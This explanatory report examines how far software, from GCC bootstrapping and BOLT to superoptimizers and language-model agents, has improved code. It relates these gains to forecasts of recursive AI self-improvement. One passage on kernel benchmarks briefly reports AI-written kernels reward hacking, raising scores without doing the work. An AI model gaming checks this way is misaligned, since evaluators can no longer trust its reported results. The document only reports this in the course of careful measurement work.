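# How far software has improved its own code, and where the gains ran out

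## What does it mean for a program to improve its own code?

Self-improving software is software that changes program code, its own or another program's, so that the code does better by some measure, usually speed but sometimes memory use or the number of tasks solved. The idea is nearly as old as programming. Compilers translate programs and often make them faster, and many compilers translate themselves. Superoptimizers search for the best sequence of instructions for a small task. Genetic improvement tools mutate existing programs and keep the versions that do better. Since 2025, agents built on language models (AI systems that write text and code) have also rewritten programs, including the programs that run the agents.

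AI forecasters are interested in programs that improve their own code because AI systems are software too. If an AI system could improve its own code, and the improved version were even better at doing so, each improvement might lead to further ones. Decades of ordinary optimization may or may not be a good guide to whether that will happen. Judging this requires knowing what each tool improved, by how much, and compared with what.

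### Source code, machine code, running time

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Python or C. A processor executes only machine code, a long list of very simple instructions, such as to add two numbers or fetch a value from memory. A compiler translates the source code into machine code before the program runs. An interpreter instead reads and carries out the source code one statement at a time while the program runs, which adds time at every step.

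Running time is how long a program takes to do a given job on a given machine, and it can vary greatly depending on how the program is written. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025), a lecture for an MIT course on writing fast code, compares programs that multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers. An interpreted Python program takes 21,042 seconds, almost six hours. The same procedure in C, which a compiler turns into machine code, takes 1,156 seconds. Swapping the order of two loops (stretches of code that repeat) cuts that to 178 seconds without changing the arithmetic. The new order is faster because the processor fetches memory in blocks and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast store called the cache, so the next number it needs is usually already there.

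With the loops reordered, the C program runs 118 times as fast as the Python one, but it still uses less than 0.1% of the processor's theoretical peak. At peak speed, the job would take about a sixth of a second. Programs that improve code get their gains from gaps of this size.

### Propose, check, measure, keep

Every method covered here runs some form of the same loop. Something proposes a change to a program. An evaluator then checks that the changed program still gives the right answers and measures whether it is better, for example by timing it. The method keeps the change if it passes both tests, discards it otherwise, and starts again.

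In a small, complete example from March 2026, Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, set a coding agent to work on Liquid, a 20-year-old program that fills data into web page templates. After each edit, a script ran the tests and a benchmark that timed a fixed task. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, counts 93 commits (saved changes) from around 120 experiments, and a 53% improvement on the benchmarks. One edit prepared the text forms of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, so the program no longer created 267 of them every time it produced a page. The agent found dozens of similarly simple improvements. Willison attributes much of the success to Liquid's 974 unit tests, short automatic checks that each compare one piece of behavior with a known right answer. Without them, the agent might not have detected edits that broke the program.

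Making code correct and making it fast are separate problems. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tracked an agent system as it revised kernels, which are small routines, often for graphics processors, that take up much of a program's running time. Over successive rounds, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speed-up fell from 1.58 times to 1.44. The revisions mostly fixed incorrect kernels, and those that became correct in the first round of revision had an average speed-up of only 1.16 times, compared with 1.58 for kernels that were already correct.

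Learning from earlier attempts also matters, apart from the quality of the proposals. In *JAXBench* (2026), a language model had 144 attempts at each of five kernels for Google's AI chips. When the attempts were independent, it produced a correct kernel for only one of the five, and the average speed-up over Google's own compiler was 1.07 times, counting failures as no change. When later attempts could use the results of earlier ones, the average rose to 2.43 times, and to 3.82 times with extra context in the prompt.

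With a conventional compiler, engineers carry out most of this loop before users see the tool. They think of a rewriting rule, satisfy themselves that it never changes a program's meaning, time it on sample programs and ship it. The compiler then applies the rule wherever it fits, usually without trying alternatives.

### Another program, the same program, or the skill of improving

"Self-improvement" covers several processes that behave very differently. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification changes a program's code without necessarily improving it, as some viruses do to escape detection. In recursive self-improvement, a system "gets better at getting better". For the engineering record, it also helps to ask which program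 is improved.

Programs described as improving their own code most often improve another program's code. The agent that sped up Liquid was no faster or cleverer when it finished. The same is true of autoresearch, the system Lütke adapted for the job. Its author, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an agent run 700 experiments on the code that trains a small language model. The agent found 20 changes that helped, and together they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent was adjusting a different and much less sophisticated model, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, though many readers took this for an AI improving itself.

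A program can also work on itself once. A compiler written in the language it compiles can compile its own source code. If it is good at making programs fast, the new copy will run faster, so a translation that took twelve seconds might now take ten. But the new copy follows the same rules, so it produces the same translations as before, and compiling the same source again yields the same compiler. A tool that rewrites source code may gain a little more from a second pass, because the first can expose new ways to improve the code. Yampolskiy suggests a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, shrinking to nothing after a few more. These figures are guesses about the typical pattern, not measurements.

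Forecasters worry about a program that improves its own ability to find improvements. For example, a tool might try edits at random and find one useful edit per thousand tries. If it ran on its own code, it could find an edit that makes it skip hopeless candidates, and then find one useful edit per five hundred tries. It would find the next edit of this kind sooner, and that edit might speed up the search again. Whether these improvements accelerate or die out depends on how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible, which is called the feedback gain, or k.

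The last two cases overlap slightly. Doubling a compiler's speed doesn't improve the code it writes, but a search tool that runs twice as fast can try twice as many candidates in an hour and may well find a better one, so its speed is partly a measure of how well it searches. Even so, most recorded cases are programs improving other programs or programs applied to themselves once. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

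### Why a fast part makes a slightly faster whole

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and spends 20 of them in one routine. Someone makes the routine twice as fast. It now takes 10 seconds, the whole program takes 90, and the program is about 11% faster. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967, puts this into a formula. If p is the share of the running time that the improved part takes up, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster, then

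speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.2 and s = 2, the formula gives a speedup of 1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11, which cuts a 100-second run to 90 seconds. Doubling the routine's speed again cuts the total to 85 seconds, a gain of 6%. A third doubling adds 3%. Even if the routine took no time at all, the program would still need 80 seconds, so improving this routine alone can't make the whole program more than 1.25 times as fast. A user who reads that some kernel now runs ten times faster therefore learns very little about the program's overall speed without knowing p, the kernel's share of the original running time.

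Amdahl's law limits how much a program can gain from speeding up one part, but it doesn't limit the gain from speeding up the whole program. An engineer can still work on the other 80 seconds, where the biggest gain may be.

The same arithmetic applies to the improvement loop. If proposing changes takes 20% of each round, and checking and timing them takes the rest, an agent that proposes changes twice as fast completes 11% more rounds per hour. In autoresearch, every trial is a complete training run that lasts exactly five minutes, according to Karpathy's description, reprinted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. A faster agent cannot shorten those runs. Running trials in parallel would help, but the extra machines cost money.

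### Three ways for gains to run out

Yampolskiy expects ordinary self-improvement to reach diminishing returns quickly, once the "low-hanging fruit" is gone. Testing a prediction like this against a record requires specifying what diminishes. At least three things could, and not necessarily at the same time.

One measure is the gain per accepted change. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the history of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, or an average gain of a little under 5% per record. Percentages are a fairer measure than seconds saved, because a 5% gain saves more than two minutes at 45 minutes but only about four seconds at 1.43 minutes, so steady progress would look like a collapse if measured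 in seconds.

Another measure of exhaustion is the number of accepted changes per attempt. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of 700 attempted changes, under 3%, while the Liquid work produced 93 commits from about 120 experiments. The programs and the rules for keeping a change differed, so the gap between these rates isn't evidence of exhaustion, though a falling rate within one project would be. The number of attempts is often missing. METR warns that the contest's history shows only the ideas that worked, and that nobody outside the teams knows how many failures preceded the four records credited partly to AI agents.

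Another measure is the computing spent per unit of gain. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) used a language model to rearrange loops, much as Chen did by hand. It varied the length of each run, from 1 to 75 rounds, and the number of runs from which it kept the best result. Adding rounds or runs brought clearly diminishing returns, with most of the speed-up coming early. The computing needed per unit of gain can rise even if the acceptance rate holds steady, because small gains are hard to distinguish from random variation between timing runs. Detecting a gain half as large with the same confidence takes roughly four times as many timing runs.

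A plateau does not prove that the gains are over. *Lessons Learned* (2025) prints successive versions of an image-processing program that a team of language models worked on, with speed-ups over the original of 1.71, 1.71, 2.09, 9.45 and 9.50. Anyone who stopped after the second version would have concluded that 1.71 was about the limit. The jump to 9.45 came from a rewrite that removed temporary storage and needless copying of data. This is only one program, picked as an illustration, but it shows why a plateau is weak evidence of a limit unless the search went on for a while or the largest possible speed-up is known.

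### Faster than what?

Chen's C program with reordered loops is 118 times as fast as the Python version and 6.5 times as fast as the first C version. Both figures are accurate, but the reported speedup depends on which program is used as the baseline, and a slow enough baseline can make almost any change look like a major advance.

In the 2000s, many studies found that graphics processors were 10 to 1,000 times faster than ordinary processors. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tuned the code for both and found that graphics processors were 2.5 times faster on average. They worked at Intel, which sells ordinary processors, so they had a stake in the result, but tuning both sides is still the right way to make the comparison.

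Current work on AI-written kernels has the same problem. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) lists one kernel that is 12.52 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building AI models, on an Nvidia H100 chip. PyTorch also comes with a compiler, and the same kernel is only 0.18 times as fast as the compiled version, so it takes more than five times as long. The compiled version is not always the faster of the two. For another routine on the list, the kernel is 24.87 times as fast as compiled PyTorch but 0.91 times as fast as the plain version. A user would run whichever existing version is fastest, and both kernels are slower than that.

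In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models 250 kernel problems. Under the usual rules, the best model's kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch. That figure fell to 0.88 after Zhang and colleagues made two changes. They added one line of code to turn on a PyTorch setting that lets the chip's specialized matrix hardware do the multiplications at slightly lower precision, and they added hidden tests to catch reward hacking, in which kernels raise the score without doing the work. On problems that chain several operations together, the setting alone lowered the best model's figure from 1.67 to 0.88. Much of the earlier advantage therefore came from comparing the kernels with PyTorch running without that hardware. The models couldn't measure their kernels and retry, so these results understate what a full loop can do.

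The baseline for measuring a speed-up can also change. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) rebuilt several published kernel optimizations and compared them with the current kernels in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. One of the SGLang kernels already contained the same kind of optimization as the rebuilt kernel it was compared with. With stricter timing, which clears the cache before each run, every speed-up was between 0.93 and 1.07. The published gains did not carry over to this test, but they may have been correct in the original setup, which used a different chip.

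The newest results also depend on the baseline used. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 5.54 times over the benchmark's official scoring baseline, across 26 kernels on Nvidia's B200 chip. That baseline is neither the speed of the plain reference code nor the chip's maximum speed.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the shortest time the hardware allows for each kernel, based on how much arithmetic the job involves, how much data has to move, and how fast the chip can do each. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the scoring baseline and 1.0 if it reaches the hardware limit, so the score shows how much room is left for improvement, which a speed-up factor alone does not. Lin and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, ran their own optimizing agent on all 235 problems and got a median score of 0.732. The limit assumes a given amount of work, so a new method that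 needs less arithmetic could still beat it.

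## What do compilers gain by compiling themselves, and how fast do they improve?

Compilers have compiled their own source code for decades as a routine step in building each new release. In this process, called bootstrapping, an existing compiler builds the new version, which then builds itself. Bootstrapping is a good case for studying what a program gains from working on itself, and where the gain stops, because the steps are simple enough to follow completely and developers time the results.

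Compiling itself can make a compiler faster at translating, but the programs it produces run no faster than before.

### Building GCC three times

GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is a free compiler for C, C++ and several other languages, and its developers write it in languages it can compile. Anyone who builds GCC for their own machine builds it three times by default, which GCC's *Makefile Targets* calls a three-stage bootstrap.

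The first build uses whatever compiler the machine already has and produces stage 1. Stage 1 contains all the new version's translation rules, because those rules are in the source code. But the old compiler chose stage 1's own machine instructions, so stage 1 may run slowly. It may also be slow because, according to an older edition of GCC's installation guide, if the existing compiler is also GCC, it builds stage 1 without optimization unless the user asks for it. Turning optimization on saves time but makes it more likely that a bug in the old compiler will damage stage 1.

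Stage 1 then translates the same source code into stage 2, this time using the new rules to choose the instructions. Stage 2 translates the source code once more to produce stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 should be identical because both are translations of the same source code, S, by compilers that follow the same new rules. Those rules translate S into particular machine code, T(S). Stage 1 follows them, so however long it takes, it produces T(S), which is stage 2. Stage 2 follows the same rules, so it also translates S into T(S), which is stage 3. Further builds would give T(S) again, so the process has reached a fixed point, a result that reproduces itself exactly. Any speed the compiler gained came in the step from stage 1 to stage 2.

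The argument's one assumption is that the translation depends only on the source code and the rules, not on how fast the compiler runs.

GCC's developers use the fixed point as a test. At the end of the build, a script compares the machine code files from stages 2 and 3. A mismatch normally means that the stage 2 compiler has translated GCC incorrectly, which GCC's installation guide calls "a potentially serious bug". The third build doesn't make the compiler faster; developers run it to check the other two. A shorter procedure stops at stage 2 and skips the comparison.

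This check misses some errors. If a new rule mistranslates a pattern that never occurs in GCC's own source code, stages 2 and 3 will still match. GCC has a separate test suite for such errors.

### A compiler that searches until time runs out

The fixed-point argument fails for a compiler whose output depends on its speed. For example, a compiler might search for improvements until it reaches a time limit, then write out the best version it has found. A faster copy would search further before the limit, so it would produce better code, including for the next copy of itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked through this case in 2008.

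Suppose that the search, at the compiler's original speed, makes the compiler 20% faster, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. The new copy searches 20% more in the same time. Starting again from the original source code, it finds a gain of 24% instead of 20%. The copy after that searches 24% more than the original did, and finds a gain of 24.8%. With the original speed as 1, the speeds are

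x₁ = 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.20

x₂ = 1 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1.24

x₃ = 1 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 1.248

Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added: 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008. The speed x approaches a limit where another round no longer changes it, so x = 1 + 0.2x, which gives x = 1.25. Repeating self-application indefinitely therefore raises the total gain from 20% to 25%.

The 0.2 in these equations is the feedback gain, k. For any k below 1, the same steps give

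ceiling = 1 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5 the compiler ends up twice as fast as it began, and with k = 0.9 ten times as fast. At k = 1 each round adds as much speed as the first, so the speed rises without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before it.

Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic, and it overstates the compiler's gains because a search usually finds the easy improvements first. If a compiler instead has to search four times as much to double its gain, the equation becomes x = 1 + 0.2√x, and the limit falls from 1.25 to about 1.22 times the original speed. With this rule, speed always levels off, whatever the size of the first gain. A compiler that tripled its speed in the first round would level off at about 5.8 times its original speed.

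In Yudkowsky's example, the second round makes the compiler about 3% faster than it was after the first, which happens to match Yampolskiy's guess. Neither figure was measured. GCC and other conventional compilers don't keep searching for better code until a time limit runs out, so a faster copy produces the same code and k is zero. The nearest real counterpart is Souper, a tool that searches for better instructions, which its developers used on the compiler Clang.

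### Rearranging the compiler's machine code

The gains that developers have measured come mostly from giving the optimizer information that the source code lacks. A compiler normally has to guess which parts of a program will run most often. In profile-guided optimization, engineers build a version of the program that counts how often each part runs, run it on a typical job (the training workload), and then compile the program again using the counts. When the program is itself a compiler, the training workload is compiling other code. GCC offers this as a variant of its bootstrap, which made GCC 3.3 about 7% faster at compiling C programs, according to its installation guide.

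A related technique, link-time optimization, delays some optimization until the linker combines a program's files, so the optimizer can work across file boundaries. It made the Rust compiler up to 10% faster on Linux, according to Rust's *Optimized build of the compiler*.

BOLT, a tool from Facebook, runs after these two have finished. It uses a record of how the finished program ran to rearrange its machine code. The order matters because instructions, like data, pass through the processor's cache. When a large program's busiest code is scattered among error handlers and other rarely used parts, the processor spends much of its time waiting for the next instructions. BOLT groups the busy code together and reorders the alternatives at each branch so that the most likely path usually continues without a jump.

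A tool can improve a program's layout even after a compiler has tried to do so with the same kind of measurements. Panchenko, Auler and colleagues explain why in *BOLT* with an example. Compilers often copy a small routine into each place that uses it. Suppose the routine tests whether a number is positive, and the number is always positive in one place and always negative in another. When the compiler maps its measurements back to the source code, where the test appears only once, it finds an even split and can't tell which order suits which copy. In the finished machine code the copies are separate, so the measurements show which way the test goes in each.

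Panchenko and colleagues tried BOLT on GCC and on Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler. The table shows speed-ups over a standard build. In the "compiler's own methods" column, the Clang builds use both profile-guided and link-time optimization, while the GCC builds use only profile-guided optimization because link-time optimization caused build errors.

| Job | BOLT alone | Compiler's own methods | Both together | What BOLT adds to the compiler's own methods |
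|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clang, translating one source file (best case) | 52.1% | 39.9% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| Clang, building all of Clang | 36.2% | 29.9% | 49.4% | 15.0% |
| GCC, building all of Clang | 21.3% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 7.45% |

Panchenko and colleagues' headline gains, up to 20.4% on top of the other methods and up to 52.1% without them, both come from a single source file. The gains over a full build are smaller, but still large for a program that experts had been tuning for years.

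The gains also overlap. Together, BOLT and the compiler's own methods made Clang 49% faster, compared with the 77% expected if they removed different kinds of waste (1.362 × 1.299 = 1.77). Because they remove some of the same waste, whichever is applied second adds less than it would alone.

BOLT barely changes the amount of work a program does. On Clang with the other optimizations already in place, it cut executed instructions by 0.7% and jumps taken by 44.3%. Programs gain less if they already fit the processor's caches or start with a better layout. BOLT's gain averaged 5.1% on five Facebook services whose routines another tool had already put in a good order.

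LLVM's tutorial *Optimizing Clang* gives times for the whole sequence on a 48-core machine. A Clang without any of these optimizations took 253 seconds to build Clang. Profile-guided and link-time optimization reduced that to 203 seconds, and adding BOLT reduced it to 180. BOLT's share of the gain was smaller than in the Facebook tests, partly because the total includes time spent in the linker, which joins the compiled files together.

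A Clang that builds Clang in 180 seconds produces the same Clang as one that takes 253. The next round of measuring and rebuilding will be faster, but it will use the same source code and the same typical job, so it should produce much the same layout. The k in Yudkowsky's series is therefore still close to zero.

### The profile has to match the job

An optimizer that relies on measurements favors the code that ran during those measurements. In the tutorial's training run, Clang built itself, and only about 11% of its functions ran. BOLT treats the speed of the rest as unimportant.

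The tutorial then used the same Clang to build MySQL, a database program. BOLT's improvement fell to 8%, with the build time going from 136.1 seconds to 126.1. The MySQL build calls Clang with different options, and BOLT may place code for options absent from the training run where it runs more slowly. When LLVM's engineers added measurements from a MySQL build to the profile, the time dropped only a little further, to 124.7 seconds, so most of the gain had carried over from the original training. The added measurements did not make building Clang itself slower.

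A poorly matched profile can make a compiler slower. *BOLT'ed Clang* (Yakubova and Meijer, 2025) reports tests of several versions of Clang on Arm processors. Clang 20 built with profiles, link-time optimization and BOLT was 27% faster than a standard build of Clang 20. Earlier versions built with the same methods had been 4% slower than the standard build when compiling the database program SQLite, and were also slower on several other C programs. Yakubova and Meijer suspected the training workload, which was LLVM's own source code and therefore modern C++ rather than C.

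With Clang 20, the loss on SQLite became a 20% gain. LLVM's developers had added one of the project's libraries to the training workload, and Yakubova and Meijer credit this with a big improvement. They also added a set of test programs, mostly in C, to the profile. This gained another 6% for Clang 19 but less than 2% for Clang 20, whose profile already covered the common cases.

In 2017, GCC's developers tried to improve the training for its profile-guided build, and the attempt shows how an optimization can fail without anyone noticing. The build profiled the compiler only while it compiled some supporting libraries. Liška (2017), in *Introduce 4-stages profiledbootstrap to get a better profile*, proposed adding a stage that would profile the compiler while it compiled a whole compiler. Another developer, Markus Trippelsdorf, timed the old and new builds on a large C++ file, ten runs each.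 The averages were 15.80 and 15.79 seconds, a difference well within the random variation between runs.

Three months later Liška noticed that the last stage of the new build wasn't loading any profile data because it was looking in the wrong folder. Correcting the folder name fixed it. The earlier timing therefore doesn't show whether fuller training helps, because the compiler being timed may have been built without the data. No correctness check would have caught the mistake, since a compiler built without profile data still translates everything correctly and is only slower than it should be.

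The measuring and rebuilding also take time, which users recover only through faster compiling later. In 2026 a developer combined profile-guided optimization with other settings to build a copy of GCC 16.1 for one particular laptop. The build took 72 minutes on 16 processor cores, according to peter0x44's *Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster*. A summary of the post, daily.dev's *Building a host tuned GCC to make GCC compile faster*, reports that the new compiler cut compile time by 12% to 24% compared with the GCC that comes with the operating system Arch Linux. At those rates, it saves 72 minutes only after doing work that would have taken the Arch version five to ten hours. A company that compiles all day would soon recover the time, but someone who compiles a small program once a week would need years.

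### Applying a specializer to itself

Bootstrapping a compiler produces a faster copy of the same compiler. Partial evaluation is a stronger form of self-application because it can produce a different kind of tool.

A partial evaluator, or specializer, takes a program with two inputs and a fixed value for one of them, and produces a new program that needs only the other input. For example, a program might raise a number x to the power n by multiplying in a loop and checking a counter each time. If n is always 3, a specializer can replace this program with x × x × x, which needs no loop or counter because the specializer has already done the work that depends only on n.

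In 1971 the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw what this would do to an interpreter. An interpreter has two inputs, a program to run and the data for that program. Write mix for the specializer, its traditional name, and mix(p, a) for the result of fixing the first input of program p at the value a. The three equations known as the Futamura projections are then

mix(interpreter, program) = a compiled version of the program

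mix(mix, interpreter) = a compiler

mix(mix, mix) = a generator of compilers

In the top line, the specializer fixes the interpreter's first input to one particular program. The result can run only that program, and it no longer has to read and interpret each statement, so it works like a translation of the program.

The middle line works because mix is itself a program with two inputs. If the first is always the same interpreter, the resulting program takes any program for that interpreter and returns a compiled version, so it is a compiler that nobody had to write. In the bottom line, mix's first input is always mix itself, and the resulting program takes an interpreter for any language and returns a compiler for that language. Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard, at the University of Copenhagen, got this to work in practice in 1985.

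The possible speed-up depends on how much time the interpreter wastes. In Chen's comparison, compiled C multiplied matrices 18 times as fast as interpreted Python. That result comes from a C compiler, not partial evaluation, but it indicates how large the waste can be. By Amdahl's law, if an interpreter spends 90% of its time reading statements and deciding what to do, removing all of that work makes the program ten times as fast. Specializing the interpreter for the same program again gains nothing, because that work is already gone.

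Self-application also reaches a fixed point here, although it takes a step longer. The compiler generator, G, takes any program p and returns mix(mix, p). If p is mix, G returns mix(mix, mix), which is G itself. G's only advantage over plain mix is speed. Given an interpreter, it produces the same compiler that mix would, but faster, because part of the work is already done.

### Eighteen years to double

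If compiling a compiler with itself leaves its translations unchanged, better translations must come from elsewhere, in practice from engineers who think of new rules. Compiler researchers have been sensitive about the pace of improvement since 1998, when one of them, Todd Proebsting of Microsoft, proposed a law modeled on Moore's law. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Proebsting's law holds that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, a gain of about 3.9% a year.

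The law was partly a joke. Proebsting assumed that switching on a compiler's optimizations makes a program about four times as fast, and that optimization research had been going on for about 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18 years. Scott (2001) points out in *On Proebsting's Law* that Proebsting picked the 4 and the 36 to give 18, an echo of the 18 months in popular versions of Moore's law.

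Scott ran the experiment that Proebsting had suggested, using SPEC95, a standard collection of programs for timing computers, on a Digital workstation. Programs that work mostly with whole numbers, which include most everyday software, ran 3.3 times as fast with the optimizations as without them. Scientific programs, which work mostly with fractional numbers, ran 8.1 times as fast, although individual programs ranged from 3.5 to 17.3. Scott dates the start of research on optimizing compilers to 1955. Over the following 45 years, these speedups amount to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

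The experiment measures the total effect of optimization at a single point in time, and dividing by 45 assumes a steady pace, so it can't show whether most of the gain came in the 1960s or the 1990s. It also leaves out some of what researchers achieved, because a compiler with its optimizations switched off still uses some techniques that the first compilers lacked. Scott acknowledges this bias. A baseline closer to those first compilers would raise the yearly figures somewhat, but only an enormous correction would bring them near the pace of hardware improvement.

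Scott also quotes the computer scientist Bill Pugh's reply that nobody is going to give up a 3.3-fold speed-up when it is available. Slow improvement can still add up to a useful gain. Proebsting himself concluded that researchers should work less on speed and more on making programmers productive.

### Old programs, new compilers

Comparing several versions of one compiler on the same machine shows better whether the pace has changed. The Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) analyzes timings that Vladimir Makarov made with nine releases of GCC from 2003 to 2010. On programs that work with whole numbers, the speed of the compiled code rose by around 0.6% per release for 32-bit code and 1.4% for 64-bit code. With about one release a year, speed would take about 50 years to double for 64-bit code and more than a century for 32-bit code.

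The collection includes a version of GCC, so the timings include GCC compiling GCC. The copy compiled by the newest release scored 11% higher than the one compiled by the oldest. That gain took seven years of engineering on the translation rules, and Clang gained more from BOLT in one step. GCC's score rose by more than 6% in the first three releases, lost most of that gain over the next three, and recovered later.

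The Shape of Code offers two main explanations for the slow pace. GCC may have run out of worthwhile optimizations, or the benchmark may no longer detect improvements because developers had been tuning GCC on these same programs for years. Makarov timed each program only once, which adds some noise. A reader named Magnus objected that the test made every release generate code for the Pentium 4, an old processor, and so missed any improvement in GCC's code for newer ones. The author agreed that this would be worth measuring. Magnus also mentioned whole-program optimization, which the standard settings leave out, but Makarov's few timings of it were no more impressive than the rest.

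One set of results was much better. For floating-point programs in C, which work with fractional numbers, 32-bit code improved by 12% per release, but the margin of error was wide and there were only four such programs.

The programmer Arseny Kapoulkine (2022) made a similar comparison for LLVM in *On Proebsting's Law*, compiling the same graphics library with version 2.7, from 2010, and version 11, from 2020. Proebsting's law predicts code about 50% faster from the newer version, but the gain was typically 10% to 20%. Across twelve routines, the newer code's running time ranged from a quarter less than the older code's to 5% more. Kapoulkine suggested changing the law to a doubling of speed every 50 years, with an interval that keeps growing.

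The newer compiler, LLVM 11, also took much longer to compile code. With a common optimization setting, the build time rose from 0.62 seconds to 1.35, or about 2.2 times as long. With optimization off, it rose by only 13%, so nearly all the extra time went into optimizing. When LLVM 11 compiles itself, the speed it gains from its own better translations is far too small to offset the additional work its optimizer does.

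Kapoulkine spent an evening on the test and warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from it. The library had also been carefully tuned by hand for years, leaving less for a compiler to improve, so ordinary code might have gained more.

Recent versions of LLVM appear to have improved faster than Proebsting's law predicts. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compares LLVM 20, then nearly a year old, with LLVM 22 on three machines, using SPEC CPU 2026, the newest edition of the standard benchmark. The unofficial overall scores rose by 1.5% to 7.9%, depending on the machine and the set of programs. Several of these gains exceed the law's prediction for one year.

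However, the speed of most individual programs hardly changed. Much of the gain in the whole-number set came from one program that runs queries on encrypted data. It became 63% faster on the Intel machine, 90% faster on the AMD one and 129% faster on Nvidia's. The overall score is a geometric mean, which counts every program's speed-up equally, so in a set of a dozen programs, one that becomes 63% faster raises the mean by about 4% even if the other eleven stay the same. ServeTheHome couldn't say which change in LLVM was responsible.

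The scientific set also had an outlier, a translation program that became 110% faster on the Nvidia machine. That put the Nvidia machine only slightly ahead of the AMD machine on that program. ServeTheHome suspects that LLVM 20 had been slowing the Nvidia chip down, and that the new version mainly fixed this problem. Gains like these help anyone who runs the affected program, but they come from fixing particular weaknesses, and each weakness can be fixed only once.

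SPEC's rules let compiler developers study the benchmark programs and look for optimizations that help those programs, provided the same optimizations also help independent ones. The rules forbid reward hacking, where developers raise scores with tricks that work only on the benchmark. Even so, scores tend to rise most just after a new edition of the benchmark appears, as developers start work on a fresh set of programs. A comparison from a benchmark's first week is therefore a poor guide to how fast compilers will improve over the next decade.

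All of these tests run old or fixed programs through successive versions of a compiler whose basic design stays the same. The result for the Racket language is very different. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021) times one program, which draws the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure, on versions of Racket from 2004 and 2021. The time fell from 18.57 seconds to 1.18, a 15.7-fold speedup, which means speed doubled every 4.3 years. A version of the program that uses features added to Racket since 2004 took 0.26 seconds, and one that also runs on several processor cores took 0.13.

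This is a single benchmark, and the 2004 version of Racket had far more room for improvement than GCC or LLVM did. But in those 17 years Racket's developers had completely overhauled the language's internals, and they now build it on a different compiler, Chez Scheme. New language features also matter, because programmers can use them to give the compiler information that the old program couldn't express. Tests that recompile 20-year-old code don't measure that benefit.

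## How much faster is code found by searching for the best instructions?

A conventional compiler applies rewriting rules that engineers devised. A superoptimizer takes a short piece of machine code, tries other instruction sequences, and keeps the shortest or fastest one that does the same job. On some fragments, the result runs several times as fast as a good compiler's code. On whole programs, the gain has usually been a few percent or less, and one compiler built with a superoptimizer's help ran slightly slower.

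### The sign of a number in three instructions

Researchers had the main ideas by 1979, but the name "superoptimizer" comes from Henry Massalin of Columbia University. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gives the right answers. Because it has already tried every shorter sequence, the first one that works is the shortest program possible with the available instructions.

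One of Massalin's examples finds the sign of a number: 1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The obvious program compares the number with zero and jumps to a different place for each case. A C compiler of the time used nine instructions, and Massalin thought that a clever programmer could manage with six. The search found a four-instruction version for a Motorola processor and this three-instruction version for Intel's 8086:

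```
cwd
neg ax
adc dx, dx
```

The registers ax and dx hold numbers the processor is working on. The number x starts in ax, and its sign ends up in dx. The first instruction, cwd, fills dx with copies of x's sign bit, which makes dx −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The second, neg, reverses the sign of ax. The program doesn't use the reversed number, but neg also sets the carry flag, a single bit that records carries and borrows, to 0 if x is zero and 1 otherwise. The third, adc, adds dx to itself and then adds the carry flag.

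| x | dx after cwd | Carry after neg | dx + dx + carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sequence contains no jumps, which can save time as well as space. A processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, and a jump that depends on a comparison can interrupt this.

Cox (2008), in a blog post also titled *Superoptimizer*, writes that the method works by "sheer dumb luck", and that a quick way to reject wrong programs made it practical. Massalin's first version compared logical formulas to prove each candidate correct. It tested about 40 candidates per second and found programs of up to three instructions in a reasonable time. The next version ran each candidate on a few chosen numbers instead. For the sign program these began with −1000, 0 and 456, which expose most wrong programs immediately. This version tested 50,000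 candidates per second and found programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours. Massalin hand-checked the programs that passed and never found a wrong one.

### Each extra instruction multiplies the work

Suppose a processor offers 50 possible instructions at each step, counting the same operation on different registers as different instructions. There are then 50⁵ programs of five steps (about 3 × 10⁸) and 50¹⁰ programs of ten steps (about 10¹⁷). A computer that searches 50,000 programs per second would take less than two hours to search all the five-step programs and about 62,000 years to search all the ten-step ones. A computer 50 times as fast could search programs one step longer in the same time.

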